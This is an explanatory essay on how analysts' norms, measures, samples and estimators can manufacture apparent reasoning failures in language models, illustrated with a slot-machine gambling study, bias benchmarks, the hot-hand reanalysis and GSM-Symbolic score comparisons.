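# Alleged reasoning failures in AI systems that come from the analyst's statistics

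## How an analysis can produce a reasoning failure

Researchers who test AI systems often report that a model reasons badly, for example that it shows a human bias or cannot carry an argument through. Here, "model" means the AI system under test, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program that learns from text and answers in words. "Statistical model" means the analyst's equations. Some of the reported failures are real. Others rest wholly or partly on artifacts, which are findings that come from how the analyst selected, measured or analysed the data and that would appear even if the model lacked the alleged fault. A famous example from research on people is the "hot hand" in basketball, a belief in scoring streaks that psychologists called an illusion for decades, until a reanalysis found that their measure had concealed a real effect.

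In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models $100 and a simulated slot machine that pays three times the stake on 30% of spins. Each dollar staked loses ten cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10). With a fixed stake of $10, no model went bankrupt in more than about 3% of its games. When the models could choose their own stakes, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% to 72%, depending on the model. The researchers concluded that models can take on features of human gambling addiction, such as chasing losses.

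To conclude from a record of bets that an AI system is irrational, an analyst also needs a norm (a standard of correct or rational behaviour), a measure that turns bets into a score, and a sample of games to score. Any one of these can produce a finding of irrationality by itself.

### Norm, measure and sample

In the slot-machine study, the standard for rational play is to stop at once. This is right for a player who knows the odds and wants only money. But the basic prompt places the model in a casino with a balance, a history of past rounds and a choice between betting and stopping, without stating the odds or a goal. Although it is common knowledge that slot machines lose players money, a model that takes "You are playing a slot machine game" as a request to play a few rounds has not obviously made a mistake.

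Other norms are harder to defend. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports "bias-consistent" answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases across 45 models. One of its example questions offers either a sure 100 coins or a gamble worth 150 coins on average, with some chance of losing 50. The paper scores choosing the sure coins as bias, but a cautious person may prefer them without violating logic or probability. Another example introduces an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress pants, and asks which is the therapist. The paper treats both answers as equally likely to be correct and scores "the one in dress pants" as stereotyping. Surely electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence and "the one in dress pants" is the better guess.

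Probability theory often determines the right answer to a task about beliefs, but tasks about preferences, such as how much risk to take, allow a much wider range of reasonable answers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that large advanced models often answer belief tasks rationally, while models' answers to preference tasks become more human-like as the models advance. Whether this second trend shows growing irrationality depends on the standard of rationality the analyst applies.

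The choice of measure matters just as much. In the later version of the gambling study, loss chasing is a rise, after a loss, in the share of the balance that the model stakes. But a player who bets $10 out of $100, loses, and bets $10 again has raised that share from 10% to 11.1% without changing the bet. In the fixed-stake games, where the model could not alter its stake, Lee and colleagues found that the share still rose by about 10% after a loss, compared with 58% when the model chose. Arithmetic therefore does not explain most of the rise. A related finding in their first version is less secure. They combined several measures into an "irrationality index" and found that it correlated strongly with bankruptcy (0.77 to 0.93). But 70% of the index's weight falls on the share of the balance staked, and anyone who stakes large shares in a losing game goes broke sooner, whatever the motive.

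When a second AI model grades the answers, its biases can affect the results. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had several models judge the same medical chatbot answers, including whether each answer advised the patient to seek medical care. For one chatbot, one judge found this advice more often when the patient's question lacked detail, and another found it less often. Both differences were statistically significant. The judges' average agreement was 0.118 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

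Lee and colleagues also limit their sample, computing loss chasing only from games in which the model bets again after its first loss. This excludes games in which the model sensibly quits after that loss. Suppose 100 games reach a first loss, and the model quits 80 of them and raises its stake in the other 20. The analyst can truthfully report that stakes rose in 100% of the games analysed, or in 20% of the games with a loss.

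The choice of questions can have an even larger effect. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested one model for anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned in a question on the answer. An index of 0 means no pull, and 1 means the answer repeats the number. The median index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. People score about 0.49. An analyst who used only one of these question types would therefore report either that the model is immune to anchoring or that it is about twice as suggestible as a person.

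### Bias and chance in small numbers

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of an unknown quantity. Its statistical bias is the difference between its average value and the true value. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and an analyst wants to know how unstable its answers are. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the true variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25. The analyst asks the question twice and takes the average squared distance of the two scores from their own mean. This estimate is 0 when the answers agree and 0.25 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 0.125, which makes the model look steadier than it is.

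With ten answers the same rule gives 0.225 on average. Statisticians call this finite-sample bias, because it comes from the limited sample and usually shrinks as the sample grows. Here it shrinks only with more answers per question. An analyst who asks a thousand such questions twice each will still get an average very close to 0.125.

Sampling error is the random variation that comes from observing a limited number of cases, and it can raise or lower a result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each question has an even chance of being one that the model gets right, the number correct has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

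Analysts test whether a result is more than sampling error by assuming the effect is absent (the null hypothesis) and calculating how often chance alone would give a result at least as large. Suppose a model chooses 20 times between two equally good options and picks the one listed first 14 times. A model indifferent to order would do so 14 or more times in about 6 of every 100 such tests. The result narrowly misses the usual standard of 5 in 100, which would have required at least 15 picks of the first option.

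Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real effect. If the model's true rate of picking the first option is 60%, an analyst with 20 choices has roughly one chance in eight of detecting the leaning, which takes at least 15 first-option picks. An analyst who does detect it will report a rate of at least 75%, well above the truth. With small tests, analysts therefore miss real faults and exaggerate the ones they find. Miller (2024) calculates in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that, on plausible assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. Many tests are far smaller. HumanEval, a well-known programming test, has 164 questions, and Wang calculates that a plain comparison of two mid-scoring models on it needs a gap of about 11 points to count as significant.

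A selection effect is a distortion caused by picking cases in a way related to the outcome. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on every attempt. The analyst runs the test once, keeps the 100 or so questions the model missed, and publishes them as a set on which the model scores zero. On a second attempt, the model will get about 90 of the 100 right. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme value on one noisy measurement tend to be less extreme on the next.

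### Items and repeated answers

The last example relies on a fact about language models that has no close parallel in research on people. A model usually draws its words at random from a set of probabilities, so it can answer the same item (one question or task in a test) correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The researcher can also repeat an item with no trace of the earlier attempt, which is impossible with a human subject. Scores therefore vary with both the choice of items and the model's answers to those items on a given run.

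A model that answers exactly half of all possible questions correctly, and always gives the same answer to the same question, will score about 50 on a test of 100 items. So will a model that answers by coin flip. On a second run of the same test, the first model gets the same score, while the second model's score typically changes by several points. With 100 new items, both scores change. An analyst who measures only the variation between runs of the same test would conclude that the first model's score is exact, though it could easily have been 45 or 55 with other questions.

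Sampling several answers per item reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in a model's answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Four answers per item halve the variance of the overall score, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, and only adding items can reduce the rest. Repeated answers help more in comparisons between two models on the same items, where Wang found that randomness in the answers typically accounts for most of the variance.

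Items can also come in families, such as several questions about one passage of text, and an analyst who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the result. Miller found that the correct standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was up to three times the one calculated by assuming independence. Knipper and colleagues collected more than 2.8 million responses, all from 220 scenario templates, 20 to 40 for each bias, which they filled with different names and numbers. The responses show very precisely how the models handle those templates, but for a conclusion about anchoring in general, the effective sample size is much closer to 40 than to a million.

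### The null simulation

A finding is an artifact if it would have appeared without the fault, and a null simulation tests for this. The analyst simulates an agent that lacks the fault, generates as much data as the real model produced, and runs the original analysis on it with the same exclusions, estimator and threshold. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of results that the analysis produces when the fault is absent. A real result well inside that range is no evidence of the fault, but if it lies outside, the excess needs an explanation.

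The test is common because it suits almost any design and does not require the parties to agree first on which step went wrong. It also makes researchers consider what the data would look like if their theory were false, which they easily neglect to do. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, quotes the statistician Philip Stark to the effect that anyone who gives this no thought is probably just feeding confirmation bias.

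Sometimes a hand calculation is enough to show the problem. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples describes a room full of people who start laughing as you enter, and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased. An agent that picks at random has no bias, yet it would give a biased answer two times out of three on this question, and half the time on a question with one biased option out of two. This makes a range of 17.8% to 57.3% hard to interpret as a rate of bias.

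A simple, related method shuffles labels instead of inventing an agent. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), a study of AI models on olympiad mathematics, tested whether AI judges favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. It compared the judges' marks with human marks, then shuffled the "OpenAI" and "non-OpenAI" labels 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. Shuffling is a good check on chance, but it does not check the norm (here, the human marks) or the choice of problems.

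The full null simulation also has a weakness, because the analyst must decide what a faultless agent would do. In the slot-machine study, an agent that obeys the stated norm never bets and so generates no data on loss chasing. The analyst must substitute another agent, such as one that always stakes $10, and a critic may object to that choice. A dispute about the norm can therefore lead to a dispute about the simulation. A result inside the null range also does not show that the model is faultless, since it may have a fault that this analysis cannot detect.

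### Four outcomes of a reanalysis

A better analysis can reverse a finding. In the gambling study, prompts that gave both the payout and the win rate were associated with more bankruptcies than other prompts in all four models that the researchers checked, so knowing the odds seemed to make the models reckless. But those prompts also contained more optional instructions on average, and bankruptcy rose with the number of instructions. Among prompts with exactly three instructions, Lee and colleagues found a bankruptcy rate of 27.7% with the odds and 35.9% without them. The rate was also lower with the odds among prompts with two instructions and among those with four.

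An analysis can produce part of a finding. For example, about 10 points of the 58% rise attributed to loss chasing would occur even if the stake stayed the same.

In other cases, the pattern is real but the reanalysis traces it to a different cause. When asked about invented quantities, Bose's model did repeat the number it was given. Bose points out that this number was the only information in the prompt and that using it is arguably rational. A lack of knowledge therefore explains the answers at least as well as a bias does.

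Finally, a finding may hold up. Models that could choose their stake went bankrupt more often, and not only because they were able to bet more. Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum stake. With a maximum of $70, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 20% of fixed-stake games and 62% of free-choice games, even though it staked less per round when free to choose ($47.90 against $64.50). The effect of free choice is therefore real, whether or not "addiction" is the right word for it. A single study can have several of these outcomes at once, as ICLR's post found for a much-discussed experiment with altered maths questions.

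Artifacts can also hide real failures, and a correction may then make a model look worse. In the slot-machine study, the program that read GPT-4o-mini's replies treated any reply it could not interpret as a decision to stop playing. This rule can only lower the bankruptcy rate. Bose nearly missed an entire result because of a similar problem. In a test in which a model had to divide points between two groups, the model refused in up to 23.8% of cases. The software at first classified these refusals as unreadable output because they contained curly apostrophes and it was searching for straight ones.

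## The hot hand: how a bias in the measure hid a real effect

Basketball fans say that a shooter has a "hot hand" when several hits in a row seem to make the next hit more likely. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, tested this belief with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. For each player they found a distance from which he or she made about half the shots. Most players then took 100 shots, with small sums of money at stake, and moved to a new position after each one. (Three of the men took fewer.)

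The researchers compared each player's hit rate just after three hits in a row with his rate just after three misses in a row. The averages were 49% after three hits and 45% after three misses, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed about half the time. They concluded that shooting is much like tossing a coin and that belief in the hot hand is a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people expect chance to look more even than it does, so they see an ordinary run of hits as a streak.

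Professional players and coaches never accepted this conclusion, which made the result seem an even more striking example of human irrationality. The result stood for about thirty years, and some benchmarks for AI models still cite it. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had also studied shots from real games, but in a game the defence can crowd a player who seems hot, and this could cancel out a streak. The controlled experiment was therefore central to their case.

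### Three flips of a coin

The 1985 analysis took for granted that a constant shooter, one whose chance of a hit never changes, will on average have the same hit rate after hits as after misses. This seems obvious, but it is false for records of limited length. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed why with a fair coin. (This is Joshua Miller, not the author of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.)

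A researcher flips the coin three times. Whenever a flip lands heads, she writes down the result of the next flip. At the end she works out the share of heads on her list. Eight sequences are equally likely:

| Sequence | Flips on her list | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
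| HHH | H, H | 1 |

For each sequence of three coin flips, the share is the fraction of flips immediately after a head that are also heads. TTT and TTH have no flip after a head, so neither gives a share. The share is 0 for THT, HTT and HTH, and 1 for THH and HHH. It is 1/2 for HHT, where a head follows the first head and a tail follows the second. The average of the six shares is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. A researcher who expects 50% will think that this coin tends to switch after heads.

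The lists together hold eight flips, four of them heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average falls below one half because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH supplies two heads but counts no more in the average than HTT, which supplies a single tail.

An analyst who has many sequences from the same coin can avoid most of this bias by pooling them, which means weighting each share by the number of flips it is based on. In the table, pooling gives 4/8, exactly one half. In general some bias remains, but it vanishes as the number of sequences grows. The bias in an unweighted average does not shrink as sequences are added. The 1985 analysis weighted every player equally, so 26,000 players with 100 shots each would have produced the same bias as 26.

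Pooling can also mislead when the sequences have different underlying hit rates. Suppose an analyst pools shots from two players, one with a constant 70% chance of hitting and the other with a constant 30% chance. Most of the shots that follow three hits will come from the better player, and most of those that follow three misses will come from the worse one. The pooled hit rate will be about 67% after three hits and 33% after three misses, which looks like a large hot hand even though neither player has one.

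### Why the share comes out low

Miller and Sanjurjo call the effect streak selection bias, and they prove that it also occurs in longer sequences and with biased coins. Their theorem covers n independent trials (n ≥ 3), each with the same probability p of success (0 < p < 1), and any streak length k from 1 to n − 2. Among sequences that contain at least one trial right after k straight successes, the expected share of successes on those trials is strictly less than p. The theorem applies to any record of this kind, including one of right and wrong steps in a model's transcript.

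The proof uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the researcher picks one entry at random from her list instead of computing the share of successes, her chance of picking a success, averaged over all the sequences that give her a list, equals the expected share. So it is enough to show that this chance is below p.

Say that she picks trial t, and that t is not the last trial. If t was a success, the streak continues and trial t + 1 is on the list as well. If t was a failure, the streak ends and none of the next k trials can be on the list. Her list is therefore longer, on average, when t was a success, and any single entry on a longer list has a smaller chance of coming up. So the fact that she picked t is evidence that t was a failure. In symbols:

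odds of success, given that she picked t = [P(she picks t | success) ÷ P(she picks t | failure)] × p/(1 − p)

The ratio in square brackets is below 1 for every trial except the last, where it equals 1 because no trials follow it, so the chance of a success, averaged over all trials, is below p.

In the three-flip example, the researcher is equally likely to pick flip 2 or flip 3. When flip 2 is on the list and is a head, flip 3 is on the list too, so she picks flip 2 half the time. If flip 2 is a tail instead, it is the only entry, so she always picks it. When she picks flip 2, the odds that it is a head are therefore 1/2 to 1, a probability of 1/3. For flip 3, the probability is still 1/2. The overall probability of a head is the average of the two, 5/12, as in the table.

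For streaks of length one, Miller and Sanjurjo also derive a closed formula for the expected share:

E = [n/(n − 1)] × [p − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n] ÷ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

With n = 3 and p = 1/2, the middle bracket is 1/2 − 7/24 = 5/24. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 5/16, and dividing by 3/4 gives 5/12. With 100 flips the formula gives 49.5%, so the bias for streaks of length one soon becomes too small to matter.

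There seems to be no simple formula for longer streaks, but a computer can calculate the exact values. After five straight heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads is only 35%. One cause of the shortfall from 50% is that each record has a limited number of successes. If a player makes 50 of 100 shots and we set three hits aside, 47 of the other 97 shots are hits, or 48.5%. The expected hit rate after three hits is about 46%, so this accounts for less than half of the shortfall. The larger cause is that streaks overlap. A run of six hits contains three shots that follow three hits, and all three are hits. Hits that follow a streak are therefore concentrated in records with many such shots, where each shot has little effect on the record's hit rate.

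### The corrected result

After a run of misses, the bias makes the hit rate look too high instead. Both errors lower the difference between the two rates. For a shooter with a constant 50% chance of hitting who takes 100 shots, Miller and Sanjurjo calculate an expected difference of −8 percentage points between the rate after three hits and the rate after three misses. The players in the 1985 study had a difference of +4 points, which is 12 points above the value expected from a coin.

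A more careful correction uses each player's own hit rate and number of shots. One woman never took a shot after three straight hits, so she is left out. For the other 25 players, the correction raises the average difference from +3 percentage points to +13, with a standard error of 4.7. By comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 percentage points above the median one in the 2015–16 season. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players shot better after hits, whereas Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had remarked that most of their players shot better after misses.

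The bias also made the original test less sensitive. Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated an uncorrected test on 100 shots. The test should have mistaken 5% of constant shooters for streaky ones, but for streaks of three it mistook only 2%. A test that raises so few false alarms is also more likely to miss a real streak shooter.

Miller and Sanjurjo checked their correction with a permutation test, which needs no formula for the bias. If a player's chance of a hit never changes, every ordering of the same hits and misses is equally likely. The analyst shuffles the record thousands of times, computes the same difference for each shuffled version, and sees where the real difference falls among them. The shuffled records have the same length and number of hits, so they have the same bias, and it doesn't distort the comparison. This is a null simulation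 in which the player's shuffled records stand in for the imagined faultless agent.

*The Hot Hand in the Wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2020) gives an example with 22 shots, 10 of them hits. The player made 55% of the shots that followed a hit, which is 10 points above the overall rate of 45% but 13 points above the 42% average over 500 shuffles of the sequence. Only 5% of the shuffles produced a higher figure than the real one. The corresponding figure from an older test, which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had also used, was 10%.

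On the 1985 data, the permutation test agreed with the corrected analysis (p < 0.01). Ritzwoller and Romano later proved that only a permutation test has exactly the intended false-alarm rate whatever the player's true hit rate. However, the test can also reject a constant hit rate when a player slowly warms up or tires, and not everyone would call that a hot hand.

The correction is larger for shorter shooting records. In *The elusive reality of efficacy performance cycles in basketball shooting*, Avugos, Bar-Eli and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with Olympic players who took 40 shots each. The players made about 52% after three hits and 54% after three misses, a difference of −2 points, which suggests no hot hand before correction. A shooter with a constant 50% chance of hitting has an expected difference of −20 points over 40 shots, so the corrected difference is about +18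 points. This estimate is rough because Miller and Sanjurjo could not get the raw data and worked from published averages, and because a player who takes 40 shots has only about five that follow three hits.

### One streaky player and too few shots

The corrected average is weak evidence of how many of the players had a hot hand. An analyst who tests 26 constant shooters at the 5% level has a 74% chance of finding at least one who looks streaky. Ritzwoller and Romano therefore applied a stricter rule that limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Under this rule, the most extreme player needs a p-value below about 0.002. Only one player, listed in the data set as "Shooter 109", passed consistently. He missed his first nine shots, soon made 16 of 17, then missed 15 of 18, and then made 16 in a row.

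Ritzwoller and Romano also tested all the players jointly, using streaks of one to four shots and two measures for each length. With everyone included, the difference between hit rates after three hits and after three misses gave a p-value of 0.004. The results for streaks of two were also significant, but those for streaks of one and four were not. When they left out Shooter 109, only the difference for streaks of three remained significant at the 5% level. They concluded that any evidence of streakiness in the 1985 data "appears to be confined to Shooter 109".

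This overstates the case somewhat. Miller and Sanjurjo built their reanalysis on the version that survives, and they chose it because people tend to see a streak from the third success onwards. In their player-by-player figures, the average corrected difference without Shooter 109 is still about +11 points. Leaving him out weakens the evidence much more than it lowers the estimate. A sceptic can fairly reply that one surviving version out of eight is weak support.

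Their argument about statistical power is harder to answer. They suppose that half of all players are streaky, and that a streaky player's hit rate rises by 3.8 points after three hits and falls by 3.8 points after three misses. (This is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA players' shooting percentages.) By their formula, an experiment needs roughly 17,000 shots to have an 80% chance of detecting this pattern. The 1985 experiment had 2,515, so its chance was about one in four. None of the four shooting experiments they examined had adequate power to detect it. Under these assumptions, the hit rate after three hits is on average only 3.8 points higher than after three misses, across all players. An estimate with a standard error of 4.7 points must reach about 8 points to be significant. If the true difference is 3.8 points, any significant estimate from an experiment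 of this size is therefore at least twice too large.

The corrected estimates get smaller as the records get longer. They are +18 points with 40 shots per player, +13 with about 100, and +8 in the NBA's three-point contest, where the average player in the data took about 166. Two further experiments, with 540 and more than 900 shots per player, gave +7 and +4. These studies had different players and settings, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to rely on the figure of 13.

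Miller and Sanjurjo think their estimates are too low, because three hits in a row are only a rough sign that a player is hot. Suppose a player is hot for one shot in ten, hits 75% when hot and 45% otherwise, and stays in the same state for several shots at a time. After three hits, the chance that he is hot is only about one in three. His hit rate will be about 55% after three hits and 45% after three misses, so a real difference of 30 percentage points appears as 10. Statisticians call this attenuation. A comment under *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the same objection to people who accept that the hot hand exists but insist it must be small.

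Both points can be true, since one concerns the rise in a player's underlying ability and the other the rise in his measured hit rate. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the data cannot support a strong statement about the size of the effect, "either small or substantial". That seems right, and it weakens the 1985 conclusion as much as the reanalysis. The experiment would usually miss a moderate hot hand, so failing to find one was not good evidence that players have none.

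Real games supply far more shots, but the analyst has to allow for their difficulty. Pelechrinis and Winston used about 200,000 shots from each of two NBA seasons. They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of making each shot from factors such as the distance to the basket and to the nearest defender, then simulated how each player would have done if only shot difficulty mattered. At least 24 of the 153 players did significantly better than expected after one hit, and the same was true after two, three and four hits in a row. Chance would produce about eight. On average, though, players did slightly worse than expected after hits. The network may miss some of the defence's response to a hot player, or players may grow overconfident. On this evidence, some players have a hot hand in games, but most do not.

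### Whether people believe in too strong a hot hand

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky argued that there is no hot hand, so belief in it must be an illusion. The reanalysis removes that premise. But according to another post on Gelman's blog, *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), two of the paper's three findings still hold at some level: fans greatly overrate the effect, and people see hot hands even in completely random sequences.

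The evidence on fans comes from a survey of 100 people at Cornell and Stanford. They imagined a player who makes half of his shots, and on average they expected him to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss, a difference of 19 points after a single shot. In the experiment, Miller and Sanjurjo's corrected difference after two hits or misses in a row is 5.4 points. Attenuation does not explain this gap, because the survey asked about the hit rate itself and not about a hidden state of being hot. Ritzwoller and Romano object, with some justification, that answers about an imaginary player are unreliable and that the wording may have hinted at streaks.

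Miller and Sanjurjo's evidence on beliefs is more favourable to people who believe in the hot hand. In one of their studies, semi-professional players ranked their teammates by how much each improved after three hits, without having watched the experiment that measured this. The rankings matched the measured improvements well (a correlation of 0.60 in absolute value). In the 1985 experiment, people bet on the coming shot, and the original analysis found that they could not predict it. When Miller and Sanjurjo combined the data from all the bettors, they found that players' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit.

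These results show that people can tell to some extent who is hot and when, but not that they judge the size of the effect correctly. A bettor who is right slightly more often than chance may still believe in a hot hand five times as strong as the real one. Benjamin (2019) wrote in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* that the reanalysis reopens, but does not answer, the question of whether people exaggerate the hot hand, and Ritzwoller and Romano take that sentence as their starting point. Miller and Sanjurjo's statement that "the hot hand fallacy itself can be viewed as a fallacy" is fair if the fallacy is believing in any hot hand at all, but it goes too far if the fallacy is exaggerating the effect. They partly concede this when they allow that players may overestimate it.

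The wider claim that people misjudge randomness also has support outside basketball. Benjamin describes a representative survey in Germany that asked for the chance of heads after the sequence TTTHTHHH. Of the respondents, 60% gave the correct answer of 50%, while 21% gave a lower figure and only 9% a higher one. The lower answers fit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Miller and Sanjurjo suggest that streak selection bias may help sustain this belief. Someone who watches many short sequences and remembers the share of heads after heads in each, but not the number of flips used to calculate it, will get the impression that heads follows heads less than half the time.

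To settle the question about the hot hand, researchers would need to measure the belief and the effect in the same units. Ritzwoller and Romano propose that an observer state, before every shot, the probability that it will go in, and be paid more the closer these probabilities are to the results. Researchers could then compare the average rise in the observer's stated probability after a streak with the rise in the player's shooting percentage, provided that the players take many thousands of shots.

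## Comparing scores on altered test questions

A test score, unlike the measure in the hot-hand study, has no built-in bias. But a researcher who compares two scores as if they were exact may report a decline that chance could easily produce.

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics word problems that need only the four basic operations. Models may have seen its questions in training, so a much-cited paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 of them into templates in which names and numbers can change while the steps of the solution stay the same. One original question lists 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, adds a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys, and asks how many balls were in the tube (14). The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models of the time, mostly small open ones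 but also OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also varied from one set of 100 variants to the next, fell as the questions got longer, and fell steeply when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. They took these results as support for the hypothesis that the models of 2024 were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copied solution steps from their training data.

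Variation in scores between question sets and lower scores on longer questions are weak evidence of faulty reasoning, because a solver that reasons soundly can show both. A solver that always chooses the right operations but makes errors in 2% of its calculations would solve about 92% of four-step questions and 85% of eight-step ones, and its score would vary between sets of 100 questions. The lower scores on the variants and the effect of the irrelevant clause need a closer look.

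### The standard error of a score

If a model has a chance p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 90% right on 100 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so here it runs from 84% to 96%.

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Its decline of 5.9 points on the variants is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead treated the 88% as exact and compared it with the scores on the 50 sets of variants, which they treated as 50 measurements. Those scores have a standard deviation of 3.38 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.38/√50 = 0.48 points, and the same decline becomes about 12 standard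 errors.

In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend this choice. They argue that someone who truly understands a question will get every version of it right, so an ideal reasoner's score has almost no random variation. They also point out that Google's Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a question but failed it when only the names were changed. This is a real inconsistency, and no significance test is needed to establish it. But by this standard a single slip shows that a solver doesn't reason, and few people would meet it. A decline in the average score is a separate claim, and to support it the researchers have to show that the models didn't just happen to make fewer slips on the original questions. They concede that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

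This can be checked with the published figures. If the original questions are no easier for a model than the altered ones, its score on them should usually fall within two standard deviations of its average across the 50 altered sets. The paper stressed that 21 of the 25 models were more than *one* standard deviation away, but chance alone produces a gap that large about a third of the time. About a third of the models scored more than two standard deviations above their average on the original questions, whereas chance would produce at most one such model. Some decline on the altered questions therefore seems real, though in fewer models than the paper implies.

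The rule of two standard errors each way relies on a normal approximation, which treats the possible scores as a bell curve centred on the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this approximation fails on small tests. A model that answers all 20 of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if its true rate were known to be 100%. If it answers 19 correctly, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. In their simulations with a known true rate, intervals from 100 questions that were meant to contain that rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

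They recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single score on independent questions, the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, with the standard error calculated separately for each rate. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 90 out of 100, it runs from 83% to 94%, close to the normal approximation's 84% to 96%. The choice of interval therefore matters little for most of the scores on the 100 originals, but a great deal for tests with 20 questions or for scores near 0% or 100%.

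### Fifty versions of the same question

The 5,000 variants, like Knipper and colleagues' filled-in scenarios, are not independent items, because some templates are hard for a given model in every version and others are easy. At a score of 80%, 5,000 independent items would give a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the model got either all or none of each template's variants right, the effective sample size would be 100 and the standard error would be 4 points.

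Some models are close to the second case. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models. Gemma-2-27b-it answered 87.6% of the variants correctly, and on 56 of the 100 templates it got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong. If its answers were independent at that rate, we would not expect even one such template.

The originals and the variants use the same 100 templates, so the difficulty of each template affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Miller describes the same effect for two models that answer the same questions, and calls it a "free" reduction in variance. An analyst who ignores the templates loses this reduction.

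A mixed statistical model allows for the shared templates. The one that Długosz and colleagues used can be written as

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × V + u

where p is the chance of a correct answer and p/(1 − p) is the odds. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u is the random effect: each template has its own value, which raises or lowers the odds for all 51 of its versions. The statistical model assumes that these values come from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. The coefficient b then measures how much harder the variants are than the original *within* a template.

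Analysts usually report b as an odds ratio. For Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.33, so the odds of a correct answer on a variant were a third of those on the original. If the model had a 90% chance of answering a template's original question correctly (odds of 9 to 1), it would have a 75% chance on a variant (3 to 1). Its overall score fell by only 7.6 points, because scores hardly change on templates that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

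Długosz and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in b by drawing 100 templates at random with replacement, refitting the statistical model, and repeating this 2,000 times. They drew whole templates rather than single answers so that the uncertainty would reflect the number of templates. They first used a quicker method that fits the model once, but some of the fits failed, and the two methods disagreed in 14 of 132 tests.

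### Two reanalyses of the decline

The earlier reanalysis, a post on ICLR's blog, was limited to the published averages, so it compared each model's two scores as if all the answers were independent. Only four of the 25 models showed a significant difference, and one of these, Llama3-8b, did better on the variants.

Two of the four results are also doubtful because of what looks like a copying error in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table. Five base models are listed with the same average and standard deviation on the variants, to the last digit, as their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-7b is listed as falling from 50% on the original questions to 25.6% on the variants, which is also the variant score listed for its tuned version. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7b, it scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Llama3-8b is listed as rising from 61% to 74.6%, but in their run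 it fell from 55% to 47.4%.

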